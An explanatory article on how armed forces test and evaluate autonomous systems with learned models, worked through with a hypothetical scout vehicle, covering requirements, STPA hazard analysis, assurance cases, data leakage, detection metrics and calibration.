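# Test and evaluation of autonomous military systems, and the gap between AI that works and AI that is understood

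## How military systems are tested, and what it means to understand one

Test and evaluation is how armed forces find out whether equipment does what they need before soldiers depend on it. Testing produces data on how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. The methods developed around equipment that people operated, such as tanks, aircraft and radios. An autonomous system chooses its own actions in the physical world without continuous human control. Many recent systems do this partly with a model, which is a component that learned its behaviour from data.

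The US Army is reorganising around such systems. On 1 October 2026 its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered a new command for them and put a single office in charge of buying the priority ones, as Scanlon reported in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). The systems that office buys will need to be tested.

Suppose an unarmed scout vehicle drives a 10 km route by itself and reports the armoured vehicles it sees. In a test, it finds 90 of the 100 that testers have placed along the route. That is a good record, but if nobody knows why it missed the other ten, the testers cannot tell whether it would find 90 or only 40 in snow.

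### Autonomy, AI and learned models

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines autonomy as delegating a task to a machine that can carry it out without external control, and AI as one means of getting the task done. Either can exist without the other. A robot that follows satellite waypoints and stops when its laser scanner detects an obstacle has some autonomy but no learned parts. A program that sorts aerial photographs for an analyst uses AI but takes no action on the results. The scout vehicle has both, because it drives the route alone and uses a learned model to pick out armoured vehicles in its camera images.

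The distinction changes what testers measure. They judge the AI component mainly by measures of performance, such as the share of images it labels correctly. They judge the autonomous system by how well it serves the mission, using measures of effectiveness such as whether the commander learned about the tanks in time to act. A scout with an excellent recognition model could still fail on effectiveness if it got stuck in a ditch.

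In the older kind of AI, programmers write the rules in ordinary code. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) mostly sets aside this "procedural AI" because, for a tester, it is just software. If it does something odd, an engineer can in principle find the line of code responsible, which isn't possible with machine learning, the newer kind of AI.

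A neural network, the most common kind of learned model in image recognition, is a very long arithmetical formula. Its inputs are the brightness values of an image's pixels. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer produces a score for each possible label ("tank", "lorry", "nothing"). The parameters start out random, so the first answers are random too. Developers then feed in a photograph whose correct label they know, measure how wrong the output is, and use calculus to work out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error. They make all these changes at once, then repeat the process with many thousands of photographs, using each one many times. When the error stops falling, they freeze the parameters and the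 model is finished.

Nobody writes a rule telling the network that a tank has a turret. Whatever the network has in place of that rule is spread over its parameters, and a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of them. The Department of Defense contrasts this with ordinary statistics. In a regression of fuel use on vehicle weight, the coefficient is the number of extra litres used per extra tonne, but a network's parameters generally have no such plain meaning. The model's owner can print out every parameter, so the common term "black box" is slightly misleading, but the printout doesn't explain how the model recognizes a tank. If most of the training photographs of tanks also showed churned mud, the network may have learned to look for mud, and no line in the printout would show it.

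### Developmental and operational test

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing and building a system. It finds faults and checks whether the system meets its specifications. For the scout vehicle, that might mean draining the battery in a cold chamber or counting the recognition model's errors on photographs it has not processed before.

The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as field-testing equipment under realistic combat conditions to determine whether it is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users", and evaluating the results. Equipment is effective if it can do its mission, and suitable if a unit can keep it running and live with its demands. The users need to be typical because the manufacturer's engineer knows about problems, such as a cable that works loose, that a tired nineteen-year-old does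 not. An operational test of the scout would give it to an ordinary reconnaissance unit at night, with an opposing force trying to hide from it.

Developmental testing traditionally comes before operational testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), on the US Air Force, describes the two as separate phases that did not overlap for aircraft. A design that failed developmental testing went back to the engineers, and one that passed went on to operational testing. A design that failed operational testing returned to developmental testing, while one that passed was cleared for fielding, that is, issue to units for real use.

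This order suits a product that reaches a final form. Learned models rarely reach one, because developers retrain them as conditions change, and each retraining produces a somewhat different model. The National Academies committee also thought it certain that models in service would meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. It concluded that the established processes, successful for some seventy years, fail when testers apply them to AI. That is a harsh conclusion given that the committee knew of only a few examples of AI in major Air Force programmes, all added after fielding and outside the normal route. The way developers build and retrain models supports the conclusion better than those few cases do.

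### Who does the testing

Four bodies matter most for the Army. The U.S. Army describes the Army Research Laboratory (ARL) as its "sole fundamental research laboratory" (*New director takes helm at Army Research Laboratory*, 2026). ARL's scientific research includes work on why learned models behave as they do. In July 2026 it was under Army Futures and Concepts Command, which the Army has since renamed to include autonomous systems in its title (Sampson, *LaNeve to industry*, 2026).

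The Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC) runs the tests and writes the evaluations. *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* (Gaydon and Barrett, 2026), by ATEC's commander and a senior technical director, concedes that testing costs too much and takes too long. It describes the old Army sequence as contractor testing, then government developmental testing, then a government operational test, with little feedback before a final report that often came too late to influence the design. ATEC now wants to collect data throughout a programme, from manufacturers, laboratories and unit exercises as well as its own events, and to brief first results within seven days of an operational event. It has also merged its evaluation centre and its operational test command into the Operational Evaluation Command.

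Gaydon and Barrett's main example is the SGT STOUT, an air-defence vehicle that reached its first units in four years. They estimate that the older process would have taken seven to fifteen. The example shows that overlapping the tests can save years, but it is weaker evidence about autonomy because the SGT STOUT has a crew.

Above the Army, the Pentagon has a separate office for each of the two kinds of test. The office for developmental testing, called Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments, is part of the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. The Under Secretary's web page *Developmental Test and Evaluation* lists the testing office's tasks as guidance, oversight and resources.

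The operational test office has more independence, which Congress put into law. The president appoints its civilian head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), and the Senate confirms the appointment. Under the U.S. Code, the Director may give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval, and the Director's staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons. The Director may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it, which keeps the office from judging its own earlier work. Amy Henninger has held the post since March 2026. According to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*, the office oversees all the department's operational testing and independently evaluates selected programmes with a combined value of over $3 trillion, though the Pentagon cut its staff heavily in 2025.

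The department that houses both offices has two names. In September 2025 President Trump signed an order restoring "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Department of Defense (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War*, 2025). In July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would write the new name into law (Associated Press, *House votes for Department of War renaming as part of an annual defense bill*, 2026). In late October the president's order was still the only basis for the new name (EconoTimes, *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law*). Documents from before the order, and some from after it, therefore use the older name.

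### The two guidebooks of 2025

The definitions above come from two public guidebooks issued by the developmental test office. The February 2025 guidebook is for government teams testing AI-enabled systems. It focuses on the learned model, its training data and the system around it. It leaves generative AI, and a fuller treatment of models that learn by trial and error, to later editions.

The September 2025 volume covers whole autonomous systems that act physically, on land, at sea, in the air or in space. It excludes business software and decision aids that do not act. A program that recommends targets to a headquarters staff is therefore outside its scope, even if the recommendation has serious consequences, and a tester would have to use the February volume instead. Testing the scout vehicle requires both volumes, February's for its recognition model and September's for the vehicle as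 a whole.

Neither guidebook is binding, so a programme manager who ignores one breaks no rule, but may have to explain why. The Department of Defense states in the September volume that it "is not a directive", and describes the February one as consensus guidance that will need updating. The obligations come from formal policy, such as the department's general instruction on test and evaluation and its directive on autonomy in weapons. That directive does not explicitly cover an unarmed scout, though the guidebook recommends applying the directive's principles to all autonomous systems.

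### Radar and neural networks

Brian Sadler, ARL's senior scientist for intelligent systems, spoke at an Army science symposium in Washington on 23 August 2018 (slides: Sadler and Pham, *AI and Intelligent Systems*, 2018; programme: NDIA, *Army Science & Technology Symposium & Showcase*, 2018). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported his complaint about neural networks: "We have no theory which predicts performance." Tools for predicting performance existed for radar, but researchers working on neural networks were, Sadler said, "in this guess-and-check".

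The radar half of the comparison rests on an equation that takes only a few steps to derive. A radar sends out P watts. At distance R that power has spread over a sphere of area 4πR², though the antenna concentrates it in one direction by a factor G, the gain. The target scatters back what falls on it as if it had an area σ, its radar cross-section. The echo then spreads over another 4πR² on the way home, where an antenna of collecting area A catches a little of it. The received power S is therefore

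S = P G σ A / ((4π)² R⁴)

If the receiver needs at least M watts to register an echo, the greatest range at which it can detect the target is

R = [P G σ A / ((4π)² M)]^(1/4)

An engineer can work out how a radar's range depends on its power and antenna before anyone builds it. Range grows as the fourth root of power, so doubling the power of a radar that reaches 10 km extends its range to about 11.9 km. Reaching 20 km would take sixteen times the original power, or a better antenna.

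Real radars perform worse than the basic equation predicts because of rain, electrical losses and echoes from the ground, and a target's cross-section changes as it turns. Engineers add terms for these effects and state the result as a probability of detection. They still test the radar, but the test checks a prediction they have already made, and a large disagreement means that something is wrong with the radar or with their assumptions.

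Suppose the scout's network recognises tanks out to 800 m, and the developers double the number of training photographs. Sadler had no equation to predict the new range. The developers would have to train the new network and measure its range outdoors, and the result would hold for the terrain and weather in which they measured it. In 2018, Sadler described development by repeated trial, and researchers have since made some progress towards a predictive theory.

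Sadler acknowledged that networks could perform well. On the slide where they listed "No analytical framework", Sadler and Pham also showed image classifiers matching or beating human performance, and they told the audience to expect dramatic successes and dramatic failures. Sadler also objected to the upkeep. A trained network was a fixed function, and Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied machine learning to drone video, had to retrain its networks whenever the environment changed. Sadler thought the Army could not sustain that effort.

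The networks of 2018 were much weaker than today's, but testers still faced the same difficulty in 2025. The Department of Defense's February guidebook says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because model outputs are unpredictable, and the department's September volume warns of unknown performance in untested scenarios.

Radar is a high standard for comparison, because equations can predict its performance. No equation predicts how a newly trained soldier will perform, yet armies have always fielded new soldiers. But commanders know from long experience how people go wrong. Soldiers get tired and frightened, and they misread maps in the dark. Nobody has comparable experience with a network finished last month, and its mistakes may not resemble human ones.

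### Three meanings of "understood"

Understanding a system can mean being able to predict, before a trial, how well it will perform in given conditions. It can also mean being able to identify what caused a particular output, such as what in the image or the model led the scout to report a tank. And it can mean knowing where the system will fail.

With radar, one equation predicts the range, explains why an aircraft was missed (the echo fell below M), and gives the distance beyond which the radar will miss more aircraft. That makes it easy to assume the three abilities always come together.

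People can predict how the scout vehicle will perform, explain one of its errors, or identify a condition in which it fails, without being able to do all three. Testers who have run it 500 times over one training area can predict fairly well how it will do there next week without knowing why. An engineer may establish that it mistook a lorry for a tank because a log lay across the cab like a gun barrel, but can't use that explanation to predict tomorrow's detection rate. A crew may notice that the scout misses everything under wet camouflage netting, but they can't explain why or be sure that it doesn't fail in other conditions too.

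A commander probably cares most about where the system will fail. Trials alone are worst at revealing this, because testers may not have thought to try the dangerous conditions. Knowing what causes the system's behavior can help them find those conditions. If engineers learn that the network relies heavily on the outline of a vehicle's tracks, the obvious next tests are in tall grass and deep snow, which hide the tracks. The explanation might be wrong, but unlike a record of 90 successes in 100 trials, it gives testers a specific prediction to check.

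## Stating the claims that testing must support

An officer who wants the scout vehicle might ask for a robot that "scouts a route on its own". No trial could prove that it doesn't. If it finished one route in three, its maker could still say that it scouts on its own, more or less. Before anyone books a test range, somebody has to replace the wish with claims that a trial could show to be false. The scout has two:

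- It finishes a 10 km route without human help with probability 0.99.
- It detects 95% of the armoured vehicles in view.

The first claim allows one failure in a hundred routes, or about one per 1,000 km if failures are equally likely anywhere along a route. The scout that found 90 of 100 vehicles fell short of the second claim, though how much a shortfall like that counts depends on the number of trials.

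Both claims still have loopholes. A scout that took two days would satisfy the first, so that claim needs a time limit, say three hours. "Without human help" has to rule out remote steering as well as a push out of a ditch. "In view" could include a tank 3 km away with only its aerial above a hedge, so suppose the testers count a vehicle only if it is within 800 m and at least half of it shows in the camera's picture for five seconds. A scout that reported every bush as a tank would detect 100% of the tanks, so the testers allow it only one false report per route.

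### How requirements go wrong

The Department of Defense says in its September 2025 guidebook that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. It gives the example of engineers, none of them autonomy specialists, who want a robot arm to avoid objects while it picks up a tool. If they write down every detail, "the arm shall not contact objects" contradicts "the arm shall grasp the tool", because the tool is an object. If they list the objects to avoid instead, the list will omit something that later turns up in the workspace. Or they may remove each autonomous behaviour as untestable until only a general aim remains, and the designer can't tell what to build.

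Some of the trouble comes from the habit of leaving a lot unsaid in military plans, which works well with people because soldiers can fill it in. For example, a human scout knows without being told not to park in the middle of the road under observation.

The department advises specifying what the system must achieve, and how it must do so only when the method matters. The method matters for the scout, because a vehicle that found every tank by driving right up to it would meet the detection claim but give away the unit behind it. The department also wants the requirements to state which decisions the machine will make, specify the minimum capability needed, and record the conditions they assume. It concedes that nobody can foresee every situation an autonomous system will meet, so even careful requirements will be incomplete.

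### Tasks, envelope and measures

The next step is to break the mission into tasks. To finish its route, the scout must work out where it is, choose a path, avoid obstacles and cross the terrain. To be useful, it must also spot vehicles and send reports. For each task, the department asks for the decisions involved, the knowledge they require, a standard for judging them and the conditions in which the machine will make them. When avoiding obstacles, for example, the scout might have to decide whether to drive through, go round or stop, which requires it to tell tall grass from a rock.

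If the four driving tasks must all succeed, and they fail independently, each needs a success probability p such that p⁴ = 0.99. That makes p about 0.9975, or one failure in 400 routes. But the failures are probably not independent, because rain both blurs the camera and softens the ground. Suppose one route in twenty is wet. A scout that never fails on dry routes but fails on a fifth of the wet ones has an average success rate of exactly 0.99. That average will badly mislead a commander who sends the scout out in the rain.

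This is why each claim needs an operating envelope, the stated range of terrain, weather, targets, tasks and enemy action in which the system is meant to work. The scout's envelope covers farm tracks and open fields in daylight, in dry weather or light rain but not snow. The targets are armoured vehicles, moving or parked, with or without camouflage netting. It assumes that the enemy may hide but does not jam satellite navigation.

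A smaller envelope makes a claim easier to support but less useful. If the scout does badly against netting, its builder will be tempted to exclude netting from the envelope. That is honest as long as the commander knows, but enemies who have netting will still use it.

The Pentagon's core rules for buying software give limited help here. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found them less specific than AI programmes need about operating envelopes, changing conditions and how to accept a system whose performance varies. The Pentagon's AI office provides the detail in supplementary guidance, so a programme team has to know to look for it.

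Testers measure the scout's recognition model separately from the whole vehicle, and they need measures besides accuracy. In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) suggest measuring how well a learned component performs when its environment changes and whether it fails gracefully. They warn that accuracy on a stored set of test images can give false confidence, because relying on it assumes that future data will mostly resemble past data. The scout's 95% should therefore refer to vehicles on the ground across the envelope, not to photographs in the developer's collection.

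### Finding the hazards

A scout could meet both claims and still get soldiers killed. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides from about 2011, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that software can be reliable and meet its requirements exactly but still be unsafe if the requirements are wrong or incomplete.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such cases. Its main text is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Older methods concentrate on parts that break. The *STPA Primer* explains that STPA also covers accidents in which parts interact badly although none has failed. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the computer received a touchdown signal while the craft was still in the air. The computer switched off the thrusters,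 as it should on the ground, and the lander crashed.

The method has four steps, and one hazard of the scout vehicle can go through all of them.

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss here is soldiers killed when their column drives into the fire of an enemy tank. A hazard is a state of the system that comes before a loss and that designers can do something about. In this case, the scout has reported a stretch of road as clear when a tank is covering it.
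2. They draw the control structure, meaning who or what sends commands to what, and which information comes back. The commander gives the scout's planning software a route. The planner commands the wheels and the camera. The camera's images go to the recognition model, the model's detections go to the planner, and the planner's reports go to the commander, who orders the column forward.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because the controller does not give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. Take the planner's command "mark this stretch clear and drive on". If the planner never gives it, the column waits. If the planner gives it while a tank is sitting in the treeline, the hazard exists.
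4. They ask what could cause that. Suppose mud splashes over the lens. The model finds no vehicle in a brown blur, and the planner marks the stretch clear because its rule treats "no detection" as "no tank".

The software didn't malfunction, since the model gave its highest-scoring label and the planner followed its rule. The detection claim also still holds, because a tank behind a muddy lens was never "in view". The scout therefore needs a third claim, that when its camera can't see a stretch of road, it reports that stretch as unsearched at least 99% of the time. A designer can meet this claim by adding a check on picture quality, and a tester can test it by smearing mud on the lens.

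The best evidence for STPA on a learned controller is a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, which the Department of Defense summarises. A team applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the aircraft's mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight tests. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including ambiguous procedures for handing control between the human and the machine, and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Fifty is a lot to find after the official reviews, although some of the issues might never have caused an accident, and a second team using a different method might have found many of them too.

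The department also notes that the quality of the results depends on the analysts' skill, and that STPA does not itself produce probabilities. Analysts therefore list the muddy lens whether it happens daily or once in ten years.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that connects claims about a system to the evidence for them. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is about safety. Assurance cases became common in British industry after a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*).

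A small case for the scout's detection claim might look like this:

- Claim: inside its envelope, the scout detects 95% of the armoured vehicles in view.
  - Subclaim A: it did so in the trial. Evidence: in July it detected 97 of 100, which testers checked against surveyed positions.
  - Subclaim B: units will receive the same scout. Evidence: records show the same camera and the same version of the model.
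  - Subclaim C: the trial represented the envelope. Evidence: the weather log and the list of targets.
- Argument: a scout that reaches 95% in representative conditions, and does not change afterwards, will reach about 95% in the field.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue in *Assurance 2.0* that the subclaims should guarantee the main claim wherever possible, so that doubts "have nowhere to hide". This usually requires an extra subclaim. Here, it would be that A, B and C cover everything that could make the field result differ from the trial, and it would need its own evidence.

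Now suppose July was dry and all 100 vehicles stood on open grass without netting. The 97 detections are real and accurately recorded, but nothing in the trial justifies extending the result to the whole envelope. The scout might detect 95% of vehicles under wet netting, or 50%.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the result of such a gap as the appearance of assurance. The paper is about AI agents, but the point applies to any test. A test produces evidence about one version of a system, under particular conditions, using the sample points and measures that somebody chose. That evidence supports a claim about the fielded system only as far as each of these matches real use. The July trial tested the same version that was fielded, but under conditions that differed from real use.

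Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way to catch this. Evidence has to do more than agree with a claim. It has to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure they recommend, for a claim c and evidence e, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Let c be "the scout detects 95% of vehicles under netting", and let e be the good result in July. A scout that copes with netting might have a 0.9 chance of producing that result. But so might a scout that is hopeless with netting, because the trial didn't include any. The measure is (0.9 − 0.9) / 1.8, which is zero. In a trial with netting, the hopeless scout's chance might fall to 0.1, and the measure rises to 0.8. These probabilities are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough grades such as "low" and "high". Even a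 rough grade forces the reviewer to ask how a bad scout would have done in the same test.

Writers on assurance call a reason to doubt a case a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield and colleagues, 2021), the source of the Department of Defense's example case, distinguishes two kinds. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim, as the missing netting does. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a trial in which the scout missed half the netted vehicles. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written record of each doubt, with its likely impact, the assumptions behind it and the grounds for any decision to dismiss it. If somebody dismisses the netting problem because the expected enemy has no netting, a later reviewer can use the record to reopen it if the enemy acquires some.

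### The framework proposed for the Pentagon

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by members of the Pentagon's AI office, proposes building the department's whole approach to AI around such cases. Kapusta and colleagues object that separate teams now review performance, safety, cybersecurity and ethics, each with its own vocabulary. A security team may probe for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board may examine a robot's mechanical parts without either checking whether an enemy could make the robot swerve by putting a specially designed patch in front of its camera.

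Their framework uses all this evidence to support one top-level claim: within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks for as long as it exists. The work has three phases. In the first, developers describe the mission and the system, including foreseeable misuse, and break the top-level claim into smaller ones. They also decide what kinds of evidence they need and how reviewers will accept or reject the case. In the second, they test, fix and retest the system until the reviewers accept the case. The third is monitoring and reassessment throughout the system's service life.

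Agreeing in advance on what evidence is needed is probably the most valuable part of stating a claim. If the scout's developers agree in January that they need a trial with netting, they will find it harder to decide in August that a July trial without netting was good enough.

But the framework sets no required level of performance or acceptable risk. It does not prescribe how to assess risks or who should do what, and Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can apply it. Two programmes could follow it and still demand very different evidence for the same scout. The framework also defines a system as "assured" when the relevant stakeholders are sufficiently confident in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. Stakeholders can be confident and wrong, so the reliability of their judgement depends heavily on how hard the reviewers try to find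 fault.

### Do assurance cases confirm what the builder already believes?

Leveson thinks that arguing for safety is the wrong way to certify it. Someone can always argue that a system is safe, whether it is or not. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to prove safety will notice the evidence for it and read ambiguous results in its favour. For example, the scout's builder, proud of 97 out of 100, is unlikely to look for cases such as wet netting.

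Leveson's main example is the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. According to Leveson, the investigation placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. Hawkins, who quotes Charles Haddon-Cave's report at length, reads it differently. Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and a paperwork exercise that missed the key dangers. He also concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the case had been prepared with proper skill and care, which is a criticism of a bad safety case rather than of safety cases in general. The report still partly supports Leveson, because Haddon-Cave also had to insist that safety cases are for managing risk, "not assuming safety".

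Supporters of safety cases accept some of these objections. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the charge that people write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

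The reply is to look for faults while writing the case. In Hawkins's method, the writers of the case stop after each layer of the argument, list what might be wrong with it and deal with those problems before continuing. Independent reviewers then examine the result. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also writing a countercase, a full argument that the main claim is false.

This is a sensible answer to the objection, but there is little evidence that it works. Hawkins demonstrates the method on a simplified insulin pump, which can show how to use it but not whether it makes engineers less biased. Engineers who choose STPA can still use assurance cases. STPA starts from the losses and works back to their causes, so it can supply many of the doubts that a case has to answer.

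A countercase for the scout would open by claiming that it misses more than 5% of the vehicles in view. Its author would look for conditions missing from the July weather log and ask for a trial in the rain with netting on every tank. Ideally, that person would not work for the company that built the scout.

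## Testing the learned model on its own

Before the scout's builder fits the recognition model into a vehicle, testers can run it on an ordinary computer. They feed it photographs, compare its labels with the correct ones and count the mistakes. This is cheap, and in an afternoon they can test the model on more views of tanks than a test range could stage in years. *CDAO Test and Evaluation Strategy Frameworks* (2024), from the Pentagon's AI office, gives separate guidance on testing the model, fitting it into a system, its human users and operational testing. The Department of Defense added detail on models and their data in its February 2025 guidebook.

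Government testers can't always test the learned model on its own, because some systems arrive with a model that nobody outside the manufacturer can run separately. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, Sandia National Laboratories, 2023) grades what an outside team needs in order to judge a model's performance. It rates the training data, the test data and the source code as critical, and the trained model one grade lower. The lower grade makes sense because a team with the data and the code can train its own copy. An army that wants a proper assessment should therefore ask for the data in the contract.

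### Keeping the test data apart

A large network can nearly memorise its training photographs, so a high score on them is little evidence that it will work on new ones. Developers therefore divide their labelled photographs into three sets. They adjust the model's parameters on the training set. They use the validation set to compare versions of the model, such as those with more or fewer layers, and to decide when to stop training. They use the test set only after they have finished developing the model.

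The validation set can't also serve as the test set, because developers who try fifty versions and keep the one with the best validation score have partly selected for luck. The Department of Defense says it is common to set aside 10 to 30% of the data for testing, and suggests that outside testers may hold some of the test data. With 20,000 photographs, the scout's developers might set aside 4,000 and give half of those to ATEC, which would never show them to the developers.

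If photographs are scarce, the developers can rotate the validation set. They divide the remaining 16,000 into five groups of 3,200, train on four groups, check the result on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been used once for checking. Then they train the final model on all 16,000 and run it on the test set.

All this fails if the test set contains pictures nearly the same as those in the training set, a fault called leakage. Shuffling video frames is the easiest way to cause it. Ten minutes of video at 25 frames a second contains 15,000 frames, each almost identical to its neighbours. If the developers shuffle them and set aside a fifth for testing, nearly every test frame will have a near-duplicate in the training set, showing the same tank beside the same hedge in the same light.

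Say that 80% of the test frames have such a twin and the model finds the tank in 99% of those, but in only 70% of the frames from places it was not trained on. Its test score is

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.932

The developers report 93%, and the unit that takes the scout somewhere new gets 70%.

The remedy is to put each film entirely in one set or the other, and preferably to separate places and dates as well. For this reason, Smith and colleagues want assessors to check how the developers split the data in time and space. Forty ten-minute films contain 600,000 frames, but if each film shows a single field, they cover only forty fields.

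Leakage can also happen without anyone on the project making a mistake. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025) advises the Pentagon to build private test sets for language models because developers will probably train on any public test data. The scout's developers would run a similar risk if they started with a network that another company had trained on internet photographs, then tested it on photographs from the same source.

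### What synthetic pictures can replace

Armies have plenty of photographs of their own tanks in summer but fewer of foreign tanks in a blizzard. Developers can fill the gap with synthetic data, which range from real photographs with artificial fog to entirely computer-generated scenes.

Synthetic pictures add useful variety to the training set. They also let testers add snow to a scene while keeping the tank, field and sunlight the same, which is almost impossible outdoors. If the detection rate then falls from 96% to 50%, the synthetic snow caused the drop.

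Real snow might not have the same effect. The Department of Defense explains that a model trained on synthetic data will work in the real world only if those data share the relevant correlations with real data, and that usually nobody knows in advance which correlations are relevant. For example, a drawing program might give tanks slightly sharper edges than the trees behind them. A person wouldn't notice, but the network could come to rely on the sharp edges, and so score very well on drawn tanks but miss real ones.

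The department suggests comparing synthetic and real pictures using principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which data varies most. If the results are very different, something is probably wrong with the synthetic pictures. Developers can also watch for a growing gap between the model's scores on real and synthetic pictures during training. Both checks require some real pictures, so synthetic data can replace many of the training photographs but not the last few hundred real ones in the test set. In February 2025 the department still had no official guidance on how to approve a data set for a particular use, as its own rules require.

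### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and precision

Imagine that over several months the scout's camera sees 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are armoured. The rest are lorries, tractors and cars. The model's results fall into four groups:

| | Model reports armour | Model makes no report |
|---|---|---|
| 100 armoured vehicles | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 other vehicles | 198 | 9,702 |

The detection rate, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of armoured vehicles that the model reports, here 95 out of 100. The false-alarm rate is the share of other vehicles that it wrongly reports, 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of reports that are right:

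95 / (95 + 198) = 0.32

So even with a 95% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, the detector is wrong in two out of three of its tank reports. Tanks are so much rarer than tractors that the 2% of tractors it mistakes for tanks outnumber the 95% of tanks it detects.

If d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of vehicles that are armoured, then

precision = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

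Developers often build test sets with equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles, because tanks are what they want to study. On such a set (p = 0.5), the same model's precision is 98%. Precision depends on the proportion of tanks as well as on the model, so a precision figure is useful only if that proportion is about the same in the test set as in the place where the scout will work. To reach 90% precision where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, the model could make only about 11 false reports among the 9,900 other vehicles, a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.1%, or about a twentieth of its current rate.

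The requirement allows the scout one false report per route. At a 2% false-alarm rate, it would make an average of one false report for every 50 civilian vehicles it encounters, which might be acceptable on an empty moor but not on a busy road on market day.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor guide here. This detector is 98% accurate, but a model that never reported an armoured vehicle would be 99% accurate, because 9,900 of the 10,000 vehicles are not armoured. The Department of Defense illustrates this with an imaginary terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack" and is almost perfectly accurate but useless.

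Some developers combine precision and detection rate in one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. The scout's model scores 0.48. A model with the two figures swapped would get the same score, but it would be right in 95% of its reports and miss 68 of the 100 tanks. A commander would care a great deal which model was on the vehicle, and the department warns that decision-makers are rarely indifferent between models with equal F1 scores.

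Developers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The model gives each vehicle a score, and the developers choose the threshold above which it makes a report. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more tanks. An ROC curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Choosing the threshold is a military decision because it depends on whether a missed tank or a wasted artillery mission is worse.

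Testers also have to decide whether to count frames or vehicles. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme, says its early software assessed each frame separately, so its detections flickered on and off and distracted the operators. A tank that the scout's camera sees for five seconds appears in 125 frames. If the model finds it in 75 of them, its detection rate is 60% by frames and 100% by vehicles. Counting by vehicles raises the detection rate, but it also raises the false-alarm rate, because a tractor counts as a false alarm even if the model mistakes it for a tank in only one frame out of 125.

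### Calibration

A model usually gives a confidence with each label. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right, but good calibration isn't guaranteed. Smith and colleagues cite research from 2015 in which networks gave very confident labels to pictures that people couldn't recognise as anything.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Testers sort the model's labels into bands by confidence, compare the average confidence in each band with the share of labels that were right, and average the gaps, giving more weight to the fuller bands:

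ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of labels in band b, N is the total, and the sum runs over all the bands. A test with 1,000 labels in three bands might come out like this:

| Confidence band | Labels | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 84% | 12 points |

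ECE = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.10

The model is always overconfident, by an average of 10 percentage points. The top confidence band matters most because people act on it. A commander who sees "96%" expects one in 25 such reports to be wrong, but about one in six is.

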